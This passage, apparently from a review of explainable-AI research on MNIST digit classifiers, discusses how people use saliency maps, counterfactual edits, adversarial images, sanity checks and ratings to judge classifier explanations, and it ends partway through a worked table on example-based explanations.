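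As the heatmaps became less correct, participants' feeling of understanding fell less than their accuracy. With fully correct heatmaps, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This dropped to 40 percent at 70 percent correctness and 37 percent at 55 percent correctness, although both groups predicted at close to chance. Participants' ratings of this and four other statements about the explanations had weak to moderate correlations with their accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but mostly correlations near zero at the other levels.

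The theory of expected maps does not explain how people learn in a task like this. Participants had no reason to favour either class and no idea what a heatmap for class A should look like, so they had nothing to compare with the heatmap they were shown.

### Other strategies

People may also use a heatmap without imagining one of their own. In *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 20 students thought aloud as they predicted an AI's answers from tables of attributes, such as a wine's acidity and alcohol content. Some recalled earlier cases with similar values for the attributes marked as important. Others added up the evidence for each answer, and a few became confused and ignored the explanation.

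The researchers turned these strategies into formulas and fitted them to the predictions of 335 online participants. Similarity again falls off exponentially with distance, but here people compare the new case with cases they remember. When explanations showed whether each attribute counted for or against an answer, the only reasoning strategy the researchers identified from the fits was adding up the evidence. When explanations showed importance without direction, adding up the evidence fitted best in only 37 to 39 percent of sessions, and a strategy that ignores the explanation fitted best in 22 to 35 percent. Each fit used only 18 predictions, so the strategy assigned to each person is uncertain.

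The basic gradient map for a digit shows absolute values, so it also doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the classifier's score. Viewers may well use a similar mixture of strategies, and some may ignore the map and guess from the digit alone.

### Why digits should make the bias strong

No published experiment seems to have measured how strongly people project their own reading of a digit onto a classifier. The claim that this bias is strong for digits is therefore an inference, mainly from the work on photographs. Yang and colleagues asked seven people whether they could tell each pair of candidate classes apart, and used the answers as a measure of familiarity. On familiar pairs, participants were better at predicting the network's correct answers and worse at predicting its mistakes. Saliency maps weakened both effects but did not remove them. Almost every adult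 reads numerals fluently, so few pairs of classes could be more familiar than 3 and 8.

The formula supports the same conclusion. The difference between two similarities can't exceed 1, so a map can multiply the odds by at most e^λ, which is about 20 for the invented value of λ used above. With that value, a viewer who is more than 95 percent sure before seeing the map that the classifier will answer "9" would still expect a "9" whatever the map showed. The right value of λ for digits is unknown, but most MNIST digits are so easy to read that the prior would probably be very strong.

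A map can change someone's mind more when the digit is ambiguous, but the formula may handle ambiguous digits badly. Cosine similarity compares whole maps, and the gap in the doubtful 9 covers only about eight pixels. Suppose people would justify "9" by outlining 100 pixels of ink, and "4" by outlining the same 100 plus the eight in the gap. A map that highlighted all 108 equally would have a similarity of 1 to the "4" map and 0.96 to the "9" map. With the same invented prior and λ as before, the probability of "4" would rise only from 20 to 22 percent. Someone who noticed the highlighted gap would probably change their mind more than that, so the theory may need a similarity measure that gives more weight to the features that distinguish two digits.

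Researchers can also choose tasks that weaken the bias, as Zhou and Firestone did by leaving the original digit out of the answer options. González and colleagues suggest using invented subjects that nobody has prior beliefs about. Kannada numerals could serve the same purpose in digit studies.

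## Can people tell what change to a digit would change the classifier's answer?

In counterfactual simulation, people predict how a stated change to a digit would affect the classifier's answer. Someone shown a clear 9 can nearly always name the classifier's answer by assuming the classifier is correct, but may not know whether the answer would still be "9" if a few pixels were missing from the top of the loop. Two classifiers can agree on every test image and still switch from "9" to "4" at different points as pixels are removed, so a participant can know all of a classifier's answers to those images and still wrongly predict the effect of a change.

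The test is harder only if the changes are small. If an edit turns a clear 9 into a clear 4, people can predict the new answer by reading the edited digit. If most edits don't change the answer, a participant can score well by always predicting no change. *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (2021) tested people on a program that answers questions about photographs. It used a normalised accuracy under which someone who always gives the same response scores 50 percent.

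Some direct evidence of the difficulty comes from two experiments, neither on digits, cited in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022). In one, people took longer to answer counterfactual questions, found them harder and made more errors. In the other, people were less accurate when they had to introduce a change themselves than when they predicted an output from the input.

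### Opening the loop of a 9

A counterfactual image is the digit altered until the classifier gives another answer. Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem (2023), in *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals*, describe the usual search for one. If x is the original image, M the classifier and t the answer wanted, the search looks for the altered image x′ that solves

$$\min_{x'} h(x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad M(x')=t,$$

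where h measures how large the change is. Computers usually solve an easier version,

$$x'=\arg\min_{x'}\;\ell(M(x'),t)+\lambda\,h(x').$$

Here ℓ is a loss that shrinks as the classifier moves towards t, and λ is the price of each unit of change.

Suppose a 9 has a closed loop, and the classifier's score for "9" is 3.00 higher than its score for "4", which makes "9" about 20 times as probable. Erasing any one of the eight pixels at the top of the loop lowers this lead by 0.43, and the effects add up. (The numbers are invented, and a real network would not be so tidy.)

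| Pixels erased at the top | Lead of "9" over "4" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 9 |
| 7 | −0.01 | 4 |
| 8 | −0.44 | 4 |

The smallest counterfactual image has seven pixels missing from the top. With all eight erased, "4" is about one and a half times as probable as "9", much like the doubtful digit with a gap at the top. If erasing a pixel from the stem reduces the lead of "9" by only 0.05, then erasing eight there leaves a lead of 2.60, and the classifier still answers "9". A participant who has understood the classifier should know that the top matters and the stem doesn't. It is a lot to expect them to know that six pixels are too few and seven are enough, because the two images look almost the same.

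The easier version of the search can also fail. With the standard logarithmic loss and a penalty of 0.2 per erased pixel, a program that erases one pixel at a time stops after seven. With a penalty of 0.3, it stops after five, while the classifier still answers "9", because erasing a sixth pixel would reduce the loss by only 0.28.

Altmeyer and colleagues tried to turn a 9 into a 4 with a method called Revise. They note that anyone with an eraser would know to remove the top. Revise relies on a generator, a network that has learned to compress digits into short codes and redraw them. It searches for a code whose drawing the classifier labels a 4, rather than editing pixels directly. The top of the 9 disappeared and the result looked like a 4 when the generator was good, but the classifier did not accept the image produced with a weak generator as a 4.

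Altmeyer and colleagues point out that a counterfactual search works on the classifier itself, so it has full fidelity by construction. That is true when the search succeeds, but it guarantees only that the classifier gives this answer for this particular altered image. A generator that has learned to draw whole digits may remove the entire top of a digit's loop when a seven-pixel gap would have been enough, which would mislead viewers about how much change the classifier needs.

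*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) describes another way to change a digit, by transplanting pieces from a second digit. The network divides an MNIST image into a 4 by 4 grid, and the program searches for cells to replace with cells from the other image. For example, it might replace the upper curve of a 3 with the flat top stroke of a 5. It needed 2.67 replacements on average to change the network's answer. These edits are easy to describe in words, but they are coarse because the grid has only 16 cells.

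### Correcting the classifier's mistakes by hand

Delaney and colleagues wanted to know whether machine-made counterfactual images resemble the ones people would make. They trained a classifier that labeled 98.93 percent of the MNIST test images correctly, and picked 50 of its 107 mistakes at random. The participants, 42 computer science students at University College Dublin, saw each digit with its true label and the classifier's wrong one. They were asked to edit the image to help the program label it correctly. They drew and erased with a cursor on an enlarged copy, which the software then shrank to the original size. Half were also told to make the smallest possible changes.

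A pilot study with sketches followed the same procedure without the extra instruction. Five people each edited 30 misclassified drawings from QuickDraw, a collection of 20-second doodles. The classifier distinguished bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas with 97.02 percent accuracy. The two studies together produced 2,250 edited images.

Four programs, Min-Edit, CEM-PN, VLK and Revise, corrected the same mistakes. Min-Edit balances the classifier's response against the total change in the pixels, as in the search above. CEM-PN and VLK are also designed to keep the result close to the training images, and VLK pulls it towards typical members of the target class.

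People's edits to the digits were significantly larger than those of Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK (p < 0.001), as measured by proximity, or how little the image changed. Telling people to change as little as possible made their edits smaller, but still significantly larger than the machine-made ones.

Revise also changed the digits more than people did when Delaney and colleagues measured change as the sum of all pixel differences (L1), but about equally when they used the square root of the sum of the squared differences (L2). This can happen because a person with a pen changes a few pixels a lot, while a generator changes the whole picture slightly. In an invented example, a person who turns 30 black pixels fully white makes a change of 30 by L1 and about 5.5 by L2. A program that shifts 120 pixels halfway makes a change of 60 by L1 and the same 5.5 by L2.

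Representativeness is how well the edited image fits among real examples of the intended digit. The table gives four of the five measures for MNIST. Confidence is the classifier's average confidence over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. The reconstruction ratio compares a network trained to redraw the intended digit with one trained to redraw the digit the classifier saw, and lower is better. The neighbourhood score is higher for images in regions of the data with many examples. The last column scores a simple classifier trained only on the edited digits, and 100 would mean that they worked as well as 50 carefully chosen typical digits.

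| Edits made by | Confidence | Reconstruction ratio | Neighbourhood score | Value as training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 42.72 |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 43.17 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.08 | 49.25 |
| Revise | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.32 | 45.76 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 50.05 |

Delaney and colleagues conclude that people's edits are much more representative than the programs'. The confidence column strongly supports this, as does the same measure for the sketches, where people reached 0.71 and the best program 0.34. The other columns support it less. People's edits beat VLK's by less than a point when used as training data, and both VLK and Revise have better neighbourhood scores than people.

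To measure prototypicality, the researchers selected typical examples of each class and measured how similar each edited image was to them in the network's representation. People's edits were closer to the typical examples than any program's, for both digits and sketches. For example, when the classifier called a helicopter a mushroom, people drew rotor blades on it, while three of the programs made almost invisible changes to a few pixels and Revise found no solution.

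To compare 42 human edits with a single machine edit, Delaney and colleagues averaged the human edits for each digit. An average can't be further from the original than the individual edits are on average, so this step can't have exaggerated the finding that people make large changes. But averaging also smooths out the wobbles of individual drawings, and the result may look more typical of its class than anything a participant drew. This could explain part of the advantage in confidence and prototypicality.

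Participants already knew the classifier's answer, so they did not have to predict it. They could do the task without knowing anything about the network by drawing a neater 5, because a network this accurate recognises nearly all neat 5s. They also never learned whether an edit had worked. Someone who doesn't know where the classifier switches from "3" to "5" has good reason to change more than necessary, even when told to change as little as possible. So the large edits don't necessarily mean that people prefer large changes in an explanation. The paper does not report how often an individual's edit corrected the classifier, which would have been the most direct measure of whether people knew what to change.

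People also added ink more often than they erased it. This habit would help them with the doubtful 9, which needs ink in its gap, but help less with turning a closed 9 into a 4, which requires erasing.

### Why some altered digits look reasonable

The formula for a counterfactual image also fits an adversarial image, which an attacker has altered to fool a network, because both are close to the original image but get a different answer. In practice, they differ in whether a person can see why the answer should change. An experiment in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) suggests that this depends partly on how the network was trained.

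They trained networks with a penalty on the gradient. If H is the usual training loss, which compares the true labels y with the network's probabilities ŷ, the network's parameters θ minimise

$$H(y,\hat{y})+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x H(y,\hat{y})\rVert_2^2.$$

The second term is large when small changes to the pixels would change the loss a lot, so training favours networks that respond gently. (The networks in the human experiment had a variant of this penalty, which discourages sudden changes in how certain the network is.)

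A rough calculation shows why this might matter to a viewer. Suppose an attacker must shift the scores by 3.0 to get a new answer. If an ordinary network has a few scattered pixels that each shift the scores by 0.6, the attacker needs only five white specks, and the digit otherwise looks the same. If training has limited each pixel's effect to 0.1, the attacker must change 30 pixels, which is enough ink for a stroke. The network still has to tell digits apart, so it should remain sensitive mostly to the places where digits differ. The attacker would then have to draw something like the target digit. This account is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately.

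Eleven people each judged 30 altered images. Some were MNIST digits and others were house numbers photographed from the street. Every image had made one of three networks give a chosen wrong answer. One network was trained normally, one with the gradient penalty, and one with distillation, in which a network trains a second time on its own earlier probabilities. Without seeing the original label, participants typed the most plausible and second most plausible answers they thought "a reasonable classifier" would give, or "N/A" if nothing seemed plausible.

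The table shows how often people's first choice was the attacker's target, and how often the network's mistake counted as reasonable.

| Network | Target came first: MNIST | Target came first: house numbers | Reasonable: MNIST | Reasonable: house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 40.0% | 26.0% | 63.3% |
| Distilled | 0.0% | 1.7% | 23.5% | 25.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 46.3% | 41.8% | 81.5% |

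In written comments, participants called many of the altered digits from the penalised network convincing, and said that spurious noise seemed to fool the other two networks. One person found the changes to the penalised network's digits "more intentional".

The results are in the same direction, but the evidence is weak. The difference in reasonable mistakes between the ordinary and penalised networks had a p-value of 0.07 for MNIST and 0.08 for house numbers. Ross and Doshi-Velez call it a small pilot study. The percentages fit about 50 to 60 answers per network and dataset, so the 16.4 percent is probably nine answers and the 2.0 percent is probably one. A mistake also counted as reasonable if the participant found the image unrecognisable, so an attack that made a digit unreadable could improve a network's score.

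Participants here came closer to predicting a classifier than those in Delaney's study, because they were asked how an imaginary, reasonable classifier would answer. But they knew nothing about the three real networks and saw no explanation images, so they were mostly saying how they read a damaged digit themselves. The result is better evidence about the networks than about people's understanding. If smoother gradients do make a network switch answers roughly where a person would, people could predict its response to a change without an explanation.

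### Where people and networks divide the digits

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, had earlier used people's readings of digits to adjust a network's decision boundaries. They trained ten networks, one for each digit, to detect whether an image showed that digit. Each network then altered 1,000 of its training images just enough to flip its own answer. The zero network, for instance, turned zeros into non-zeros and other digits into zeros.

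The researchers mixed the 10,000 altered images and showed them to 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker labelled 250 images by typing a digit, or a question mark if they couldn't recognise one. Five workers saw each image, and the majority decided whether it showed the target digit. They then added the images and these labels to the training data, retrained the networks, used them to alter digits again and recruited people for another round.

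At first, the networks often classified an altered image as the new digit when people did not. For example, after the first training, a slight alteration to a 9 was enough for the network to classify it as a 0. Over later rounds, the features of the 9 gradually gave way to those of a 0. Across the experiment, the networks disagreed less with the human labels, and the alterations grew larger. Chalupka and colleagues explain that a successful alteration has to change significant parts of the image, such as whole strokes.

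This is good evidence of a gap between the two sets of categories. A network trained on ordinary digits can classify them much as people do and still classify as zeros many images that nobody would call a zero, because its training data contains almost nothing like them. Human labels for those images narrow the gap. However, the labels set an easier test for removing a 7 than for creating one. Removing a 7 apparently counted as a success whenever most workers did not type "7", so an illegible smear would pass, while turning another digit into a 7 required a recognisable 7.

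The task did not ask the workers about a network, so they gave only their own reading. The same is true of a much larger recent collection, for which *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated digits near the points where networks change their answers. After exclusions, 246 people had answered "What number is this image?" 116,715 times for 19,943 such digits. These digits would suit a test of counterfactual simulation, because people disagree about many of them and reading a digit would not be enough to tell what the network would answer.

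### The missing experiment

A search found no true counterfactual-simulation study with digits. Zhou and Firestone's experiment with altered MNIST digits comes closest. Participants knew that a machine had given surprising answers and tried to guess them, so they were predicting a real network's answers. But they saw only the altered digit and were not told what had changed.

Their guesses were also only slightly better than chance. The reanalysis in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people chose the network's answer 16 percent of the time on average, compared with 11.11 percent for random guessing among nine digits. The images came from the same type of attack that Ross and Doshi-Velez used on MNIST, and the two results are consistent. An ordinary network's altered digits look only faintly like the digits it classifies them as, even to people trying to think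 like a machine.

Studies with other kinds of data show how the missing test could work. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes the basic version, in which people see an explanation of a model's output and then predict its output for a changed input. For a digit, they might see a closed 9 with its heatmap and the answer "9", then predict the answer for the same digit with six pixels missing. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024), participants see how a model labelled a clip of student actions and pick, from multiple choices, the one addition or removal that would change the label.

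Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2022), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, asked people to edit texts to lower a model's confidence, much as Delaney's participants edited digits. Unlike Delaney, they scored people by how far the model's confidence fell. With BERT, a neural network that processes text, people who saw popular explanations of individual answers did no better than people who saw none. People did manipulate BERT effectively when they saw which words mattered overall, according to a simple weighted-sum model trained to imitate it. The nearest equivalent for digits would be an image that covers a whole class, such as a map of where ink generally counts for and against a 4.

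## Do ratings and preferences identify the better explanation?

Ahern and colleagues showed people class-level images of this kind and asked which image was best, not what the classifier would do. Ratings and votes are easy to collect, and many papers use them to argue that a new method explains better than older ones. But they have no correct answers, so people can favor an image because they like how it looks.

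### Votes for class-level images

The participants were Mechanical Turk workers with verified graduate degrees. Each answered 25 questions, and each question showed four class-level images for the same digit in random order, one each from NormLIME, LIME, SmoothGrad and VarGrad. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, while VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies across them. Five of the questions were attention checks, and the researchers kept the 83 surveys that passed at least four. Excluding the attention checks, each survey gave 20 votes, for a total of 1,660.

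| Method | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NormLIME | 939 | 57% |
| LIME | 438 | 26% |
| VarGrad | 151 | 9% |
| SmoothGrad | 132 | 8% |

People clearly preferred NormLIME's images to those of each of the other methods (p < 0.001 for each comparison), but their reasons are less certain.

The researchers asked participants to choose the image that best highlighted the pixels that distinguish a digit from the other nine. As an example, they showed a 4 with an oval drawn around the corner of its arm and explained that these pixels might matter more than others because they often contain ink in 4s and seldom do in other digits. An image that highlighted them might be "better at explaining the number four". Participants thus learned what a good image looks like before they voted. The description was about digits, and the survey had no questions about what the classifier would answer.

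In fact, a program could follow these instructions without any classifier. For each pixel i, it could count how often labelled images have ink there and compute

$$d_i=P(\text{ink at } i\mid \text{4})-P(\text{ink at } i\mid \text{another digit}).$$

A picture of the positive values would be an excellent answer to the survey question and might well have beaten all four methods. But it would be the same for every classifier, including one that gets half the digits wrong.

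The attention checks applied the same standard. In one published example, two of the wrong options for a 3 were images that do not separate a 3 from an 8. The checks are good at catching careless participants, since someone clicking at random would pass only about 1.6 percent of the time. But everyone in the final sample had therefore shown they could judge the images by what they knew about numerals.

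The comparison also disadvantaged the gradient methods. SmoothGrad and VarGrad explain single images, so Ahern and colleagues made class-level versions by averaging the maps of ten random images from each class. The researchers suggest that these maps look meaningless because the methods were not designed to explain whole classes. The two-to-one vote for NormLIME over LIME is more informative, because both methods build their class-level images from the same kind of local explanation.

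An automated test in the same paper only partly supports that vote. For each method, the researchers removed the pixels it ranked least important, retrained the network on the rest and measured how much the error rose. NormLIME matched or beat the best alternatives when up to half of the pixels were removed, but LIME and SHAP did better at 60 percent or more. Removing the first half is fairly easy, because the 20-by-20 box around an MNIST digit fills only about 51 percent of the frame and a method can discard nearly half of the pixels by dropping the margin. LIME's ranking was better than NormLIME's when the cuts had to reach the digit itself, although people had given LIME fewer than half as many votes.

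Retraining also changes what the test measures. Ahern and colleagues say they wanted to know how important the removed pixels are for prediction in general, not how much one trained network relies on them. So the survey and the machine test both measure how well an image picks out the useful parts of digits, rather than how faithful it is to the original classifier.

### Ratings of highlighted patches

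Bang and colleagues asked 16 graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, all of whom had taken a graduate course in machine learning, for scores instead of votes. The students saw digits with four highlighted patches of 4 by 4 pixels and rated, from 0 to 5, how well the patches captured the digit's key characteristics. The study used 100 random images per method, and about four students rated each image.

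The table lists these ratings beside the paper's two fidelity measures. Both measure how often an approximator that receives the selected patches matches the classifier's answer. "Saliency" is a SmoothGrad map.

| Method | Average rating | First fidelity measure | Second fidelity measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIBI | 3.526 | 94.8% | 77.5% |
| Saliency | 3.448 | 86.3% | Not reported |
| L2X | 1.936 | 95.3% | 65.0% |
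| LIME | 1.369 | 60.9% | Not reported |

VIBI's rating is only slightly higher than saliency's, and the paper gives no error margins for the ratings. VIBI scored higher on six of the ten digits and saliency on the other four. Oddly, L2X has the highest fidelity of the four methods on the first measure, but its rating is barely half of VIBI's.

Much of this puzzle comes from how the first measure works. It uses the same soft mask as in training, which dims the unselected patches without blacking them out. If an unselected patch retains, say, 5 percent of its brightness, it looks black to a person, but a network can still use the information in it. The researchers also drew 12 random masks for each image and averaged the approximator's predictions, and different draws can favour different patches. The 95.3 percent is therefore based on more of the digit than the four patches the students rated.

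The second measure sets everything outside the four patches to zero. Bang and colleagues introduced it to measure how much information passes through the explanation itself rather than through "a narrow crack" left by the soft mask. L2X drops by 30 points and VIBI by 17, which puts VIBI ahead, as in the ratings.

This only partly resolves the question. The paper reports no second score for saliency or LIME, so readers can't check whether the full ranking would match. The first measure also uses a different approximator for each method. LIME's is a weighted sum fitted to one image, while L2X's is a neural network trained on the whole dataset. That difference must account for some of the 34-point gap between them. Neither measure runs the original classifier on the selected patches.

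The students may have been right about L2X. If its patches encode the answer in their positions, fidelity would stay high while the patches looked arbitrary to a person. But the ratings can't establish this, because patches the classifier did use could look just as arbitrary.

### Convincing maps from scrambled networks

The most direct evidence against judging maps by eye comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that an explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same when that learning is destroyed can't have been explaining it.

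Their first test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, until no trained weights remain. After each layer, they make a new map of the same image and compare it with the original map. The second test scrambles the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 may carry the label "7". The researchers train each network until it has memorised the scrambled labels of more than 95 percent of its training images, though it does no better than chance on new images. They then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

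For MNIST, the researchers used a convolutional network with 99.2 percent accuracy and a simpler, non-convolutional network with 98.7 percent. When the labels were random, gradient and SmoothGrad maps of a test 0 changed substantially, but guided backpropagation maps still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Guided backpropagation maps also did not change when the weights were random, on any network or dataset they tried.

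With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signs of the scores changed, but the 0 remained clearly visible. This effect was especially strong for MNIST because its background pixels are zero. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

A short calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Take a digit x with 150 inked pixels out of 784, and replace the gradient with two unrelated sets of random numbers, u and v. The two "explanations" are

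$$x\odot u \quad\text{and}\quad x\odot v.$$

Both maps are zero at the same 634 background pixels. If one ignores the signs and ranks the pixels by the size of their scores, these zeros tie for last place in both maps and the 150 ink pixels take the top places. The rank correlation between the maps is then about 0.985, even if the order within the ink is completely random. If one keeps the signs, it is about zero. Someone who looks only at the sizes would therefore see the same digit in both maps and miss that the signed scores are uncorrelated.

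Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the detector's output. The researchers suggest that people are open to confirmation bias with such maps, because they read the highlighted edges as reasons for the classifier's answer.

They ran no user study, so their results don't show how people would rate a map from a scrambled network. Ahern's and Bang's teams didn't include such maps. But raters who rate a map highly for tracing the digit would have little reason to rate these lower.

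### Objections to the test

Some of the serious criticism of the test concerns MNIST directly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the digit is the only thing in an MNIST image, so even a random network responds to it. The correct map for a trained network may well highlight the digit too. The two maps can then look alike even if the method that made them has no fault.

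To separate the two cases, they designed tasks for which a trained network should rely on a different part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST image. One network learned to identify the addition and another the digit, both with 99 percent accuracy. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both maps looked different from those of a network with random weights. In another task, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and the guided backpropagation maps again looked different from those produced with random weights.

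These results show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, which is more than the original test suggested. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that even a carefully run test may be too easy to pass to separate one method from another, but they do not defend methods that ignore the network. Their evidence consists mainly of example maps, so it too relies on visual inspection.

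Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. One is that noise does very well. A common measure of similarity between maps A and B, called SSIM, includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, the terms σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. Two maps of pure static have a covariance near zero, so their similarity is near zero too, which counts as an excellent result. Gradient maps often resemble static, and this may be part of the reason they pass.

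The other problem is that scrambling the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, no change higher up can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave that patch blank both before and after scrambling. The empty margin around an MNIST digit is a likely example.

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with a faithfulness test on photographs, in which they blurred parts of each picture and recorded the network's response. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better on the faithfulness test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. On the randomisation test, guided backpropagation had ranked below all three of these gradient methods. Binder and colleagues add that integrated gradients passes the randomisation test if one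 keeps the signs of its scores.

Researchers still use the test in 2026, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic, and its results depend heavily on the measure of similarity. After the last three layers of a network received random weights, maps from one method had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but an SSIM of only about 0.45 to 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the test without SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting explanations, calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless for the task.

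If an explanation image for an MNIST digit looks the same after the network's weights are scrambled, the method may be ignoring the network, or the digit may be the only thing there to highlight. In either case, people can't tell from the image whether the network was trained, so a researcher can't tell from their high ratings either.

### Higher ratings for a less accurate classifier

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, kept the explanation method the same and varied the classifier. They made plain gradient maps for three versions of a network: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training (training on images altered to fool it), and one with adversarial training and an extra step that blurs its internal signals after the first block of layers.

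The 65 participants were graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. They saw 20 images, half from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST, and half from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Each person judged three maps per image, 60 in total, without knowing which network each map came from. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the explanation gave enough information to understand the model's decision, and how much they agreed that it made them trust the model's classification. At the end, they saw the three maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible.

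In the table, the ratings and choices cover both sets of images, while the last three columns cover only Fashion-MNIST. The faithfulness score comes from a deletion test, and higher scores are better.

| Training | Sufficiency | Trust | Chosen as clearest | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.22 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.21 |
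| Adversarial with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.23 |

The ratings rose by more than a point, while faithfulness barely changed. On CIFAR-10, faithfulness rose slightly, from 0.20 to 0.24. The published p-values, some as low as 10⁻⁴⁰, are too small to come from a test on 65 paired averages, so the tests apparently treated every rating as independent. Even so, a rating increase this large is unlikely to be chance.

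Anyone who used the trust ratings to choose a classifier would have picked the one that makes about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images in both datasets. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 80.8 percent, compared with 90.9 percent for the ordinary network. The choice might still be sensible if attacks are likely, because the ordinary network fails on nine out of ten attacked clothing images. But participants saw only the maps, so they could not have known the error rates on ordinary or attacked images.

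Participants often described the maps of the ordinary network as "too noisy" or as highlighting irrelevant pixels, and praised the most popular maps for matching the object. But a person can't see which pixels are irrelevant to a network. Tiny changes spread over an image can fool the ordinary network, so it may depend on scattered pixels. If it does, a noisy map accurately shows its erratic behavior. Adversarial training made the maps tidier by changing the classifier. The method of explanation was the same throughout, so higher ratings for the tidier maps don't show that the explanations were better.

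The sufficiency statement comes closest to measuring understanding, but it records only whether participants feel they understand. Baer and colleagues found that feeling even in groups whose predictions of their AI were close to chance. Bhusal and colleagues had no prediction task, so their study can't show whether a map rated 3.33 helps anyone more than a map rated 2.08. Even the best average is only slightly above the neutral point of 3.

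### The case for ratings

Ratings still have some value, because an explanation that nobody can read, or that people refuse to use, has also failed, however faithful it is. In Liang and colleagues' masked-digit experiment, for example, INFD ranked first when a trained network read the masks but next to last when people did.

Müller, Thoß and colleagues make the general argument in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* that fidelity scores show whether a map marks the areas that mattered to the network, but not whether those areas mean anything to the person making a decision. Maps that make no sense to people can lead them to distrust a network that performs well. But the researchers also note that ratings depend on people knowing what information they need and being able to tell whether a picture provides it.

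One set of experiments suggests that people's ratings can identify the more useful explanation for at least one task. Participants named the content of a photograph from the parts that an explanation method had selected. With Grad-CAM, this was easy for indoor scenes and landscapes but hard for objects. With XRAI, which scores whole regions, objects were easy and scenes and landscapes were hard. Participants in a further experiment rated the same selections, and their ratings followed the same pattern as performance.

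The digit studies similarly hint that raters were judging how easily they could read the digit. In Bang and colleagues' ratings, VIBI and saliency (the plain gradient) are close together at the top, followed by L2X and then LIME. When Liang and colleagues asked people to name the classifier's answer from 25 pixels, the plain gradient and VIBI did best of these four, again followed by L2X and then LIME. The studies used different classifiers, digits and masks, so the match could be partly luck.

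Legibility is therefore probably what ratings measure best, though imperfectly. Prabhakaran and colleagues' participants strongly preferred MorphoSHAP's heatmaps to Grad-CAM's, although they had named objects at least as well from Grad-CAM's masks. Naming an object or a digit is also much easier than predicting a classifier's mistakes, and none of these studies compared ratings with how well people predict those mistakes.

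Ratings are safest to rely on when the competing pictures contain the same information about the classifier. For example, a researcher might use ratings to decide whether to show one set of pixel scores in red and blue or in shades of grey, or how to scale the colours. The more readable version is then the better one, and choosing it sacrifices little or no faithfulness.

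## How do explanations change trust and the judgement of mistakes?

Besides voting for explanation images, participants can be asked whether a particular answer from the classifier is correct, or how much they trust the classifier as a whole. The main digit studies of this kind come from University College Dublin. They used example-based explanations, showing participants a digit, the network's answer and three similar training digits, so the results may not carry over to saliency maps.

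### Choosing the three digits

In Keane and Kenny's twin system, the network classifies the digit and a second program, its twin, looks up similar training digits to justify the answer. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) traces this pairing, which predates deep learning, to a South Korean group working around 1999. That group also distinguished global weights, which make a feature equally important in every case, from local weights, which change from case to case and are the kind used in the digit studies.

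Suppose the network answers c for image x. Write a_k(x) for the activation of unit k in the last internal layer and w_kc for the weight that connects this unit to class c. The unit's contribution to the answer is

$$u_k(x)=w_{kc}\,a_k(x).$$

The program computes these contributions for every training image, each time using the class the network gives that image. It then finds the three training images with the smallest distance to x. With ordinary straight-line distance, this is

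$$d(x,x')=\sqrt{\sum_k\big(u_k(x)-u_k(x')\big)^2}.$$

An invented example shows why the weights matter. The network has called the doubtful 9 a "4". One of its internal units responds to the gap at the top, and another to the slant of the writing. The gap has a weight of 2.0 for "4", and the slant only 0.1.

| Image | Activations (gap, slant) | Contributions (gap, slant) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful digit | 0.8, 0.9 | 1.6, 0.09 |
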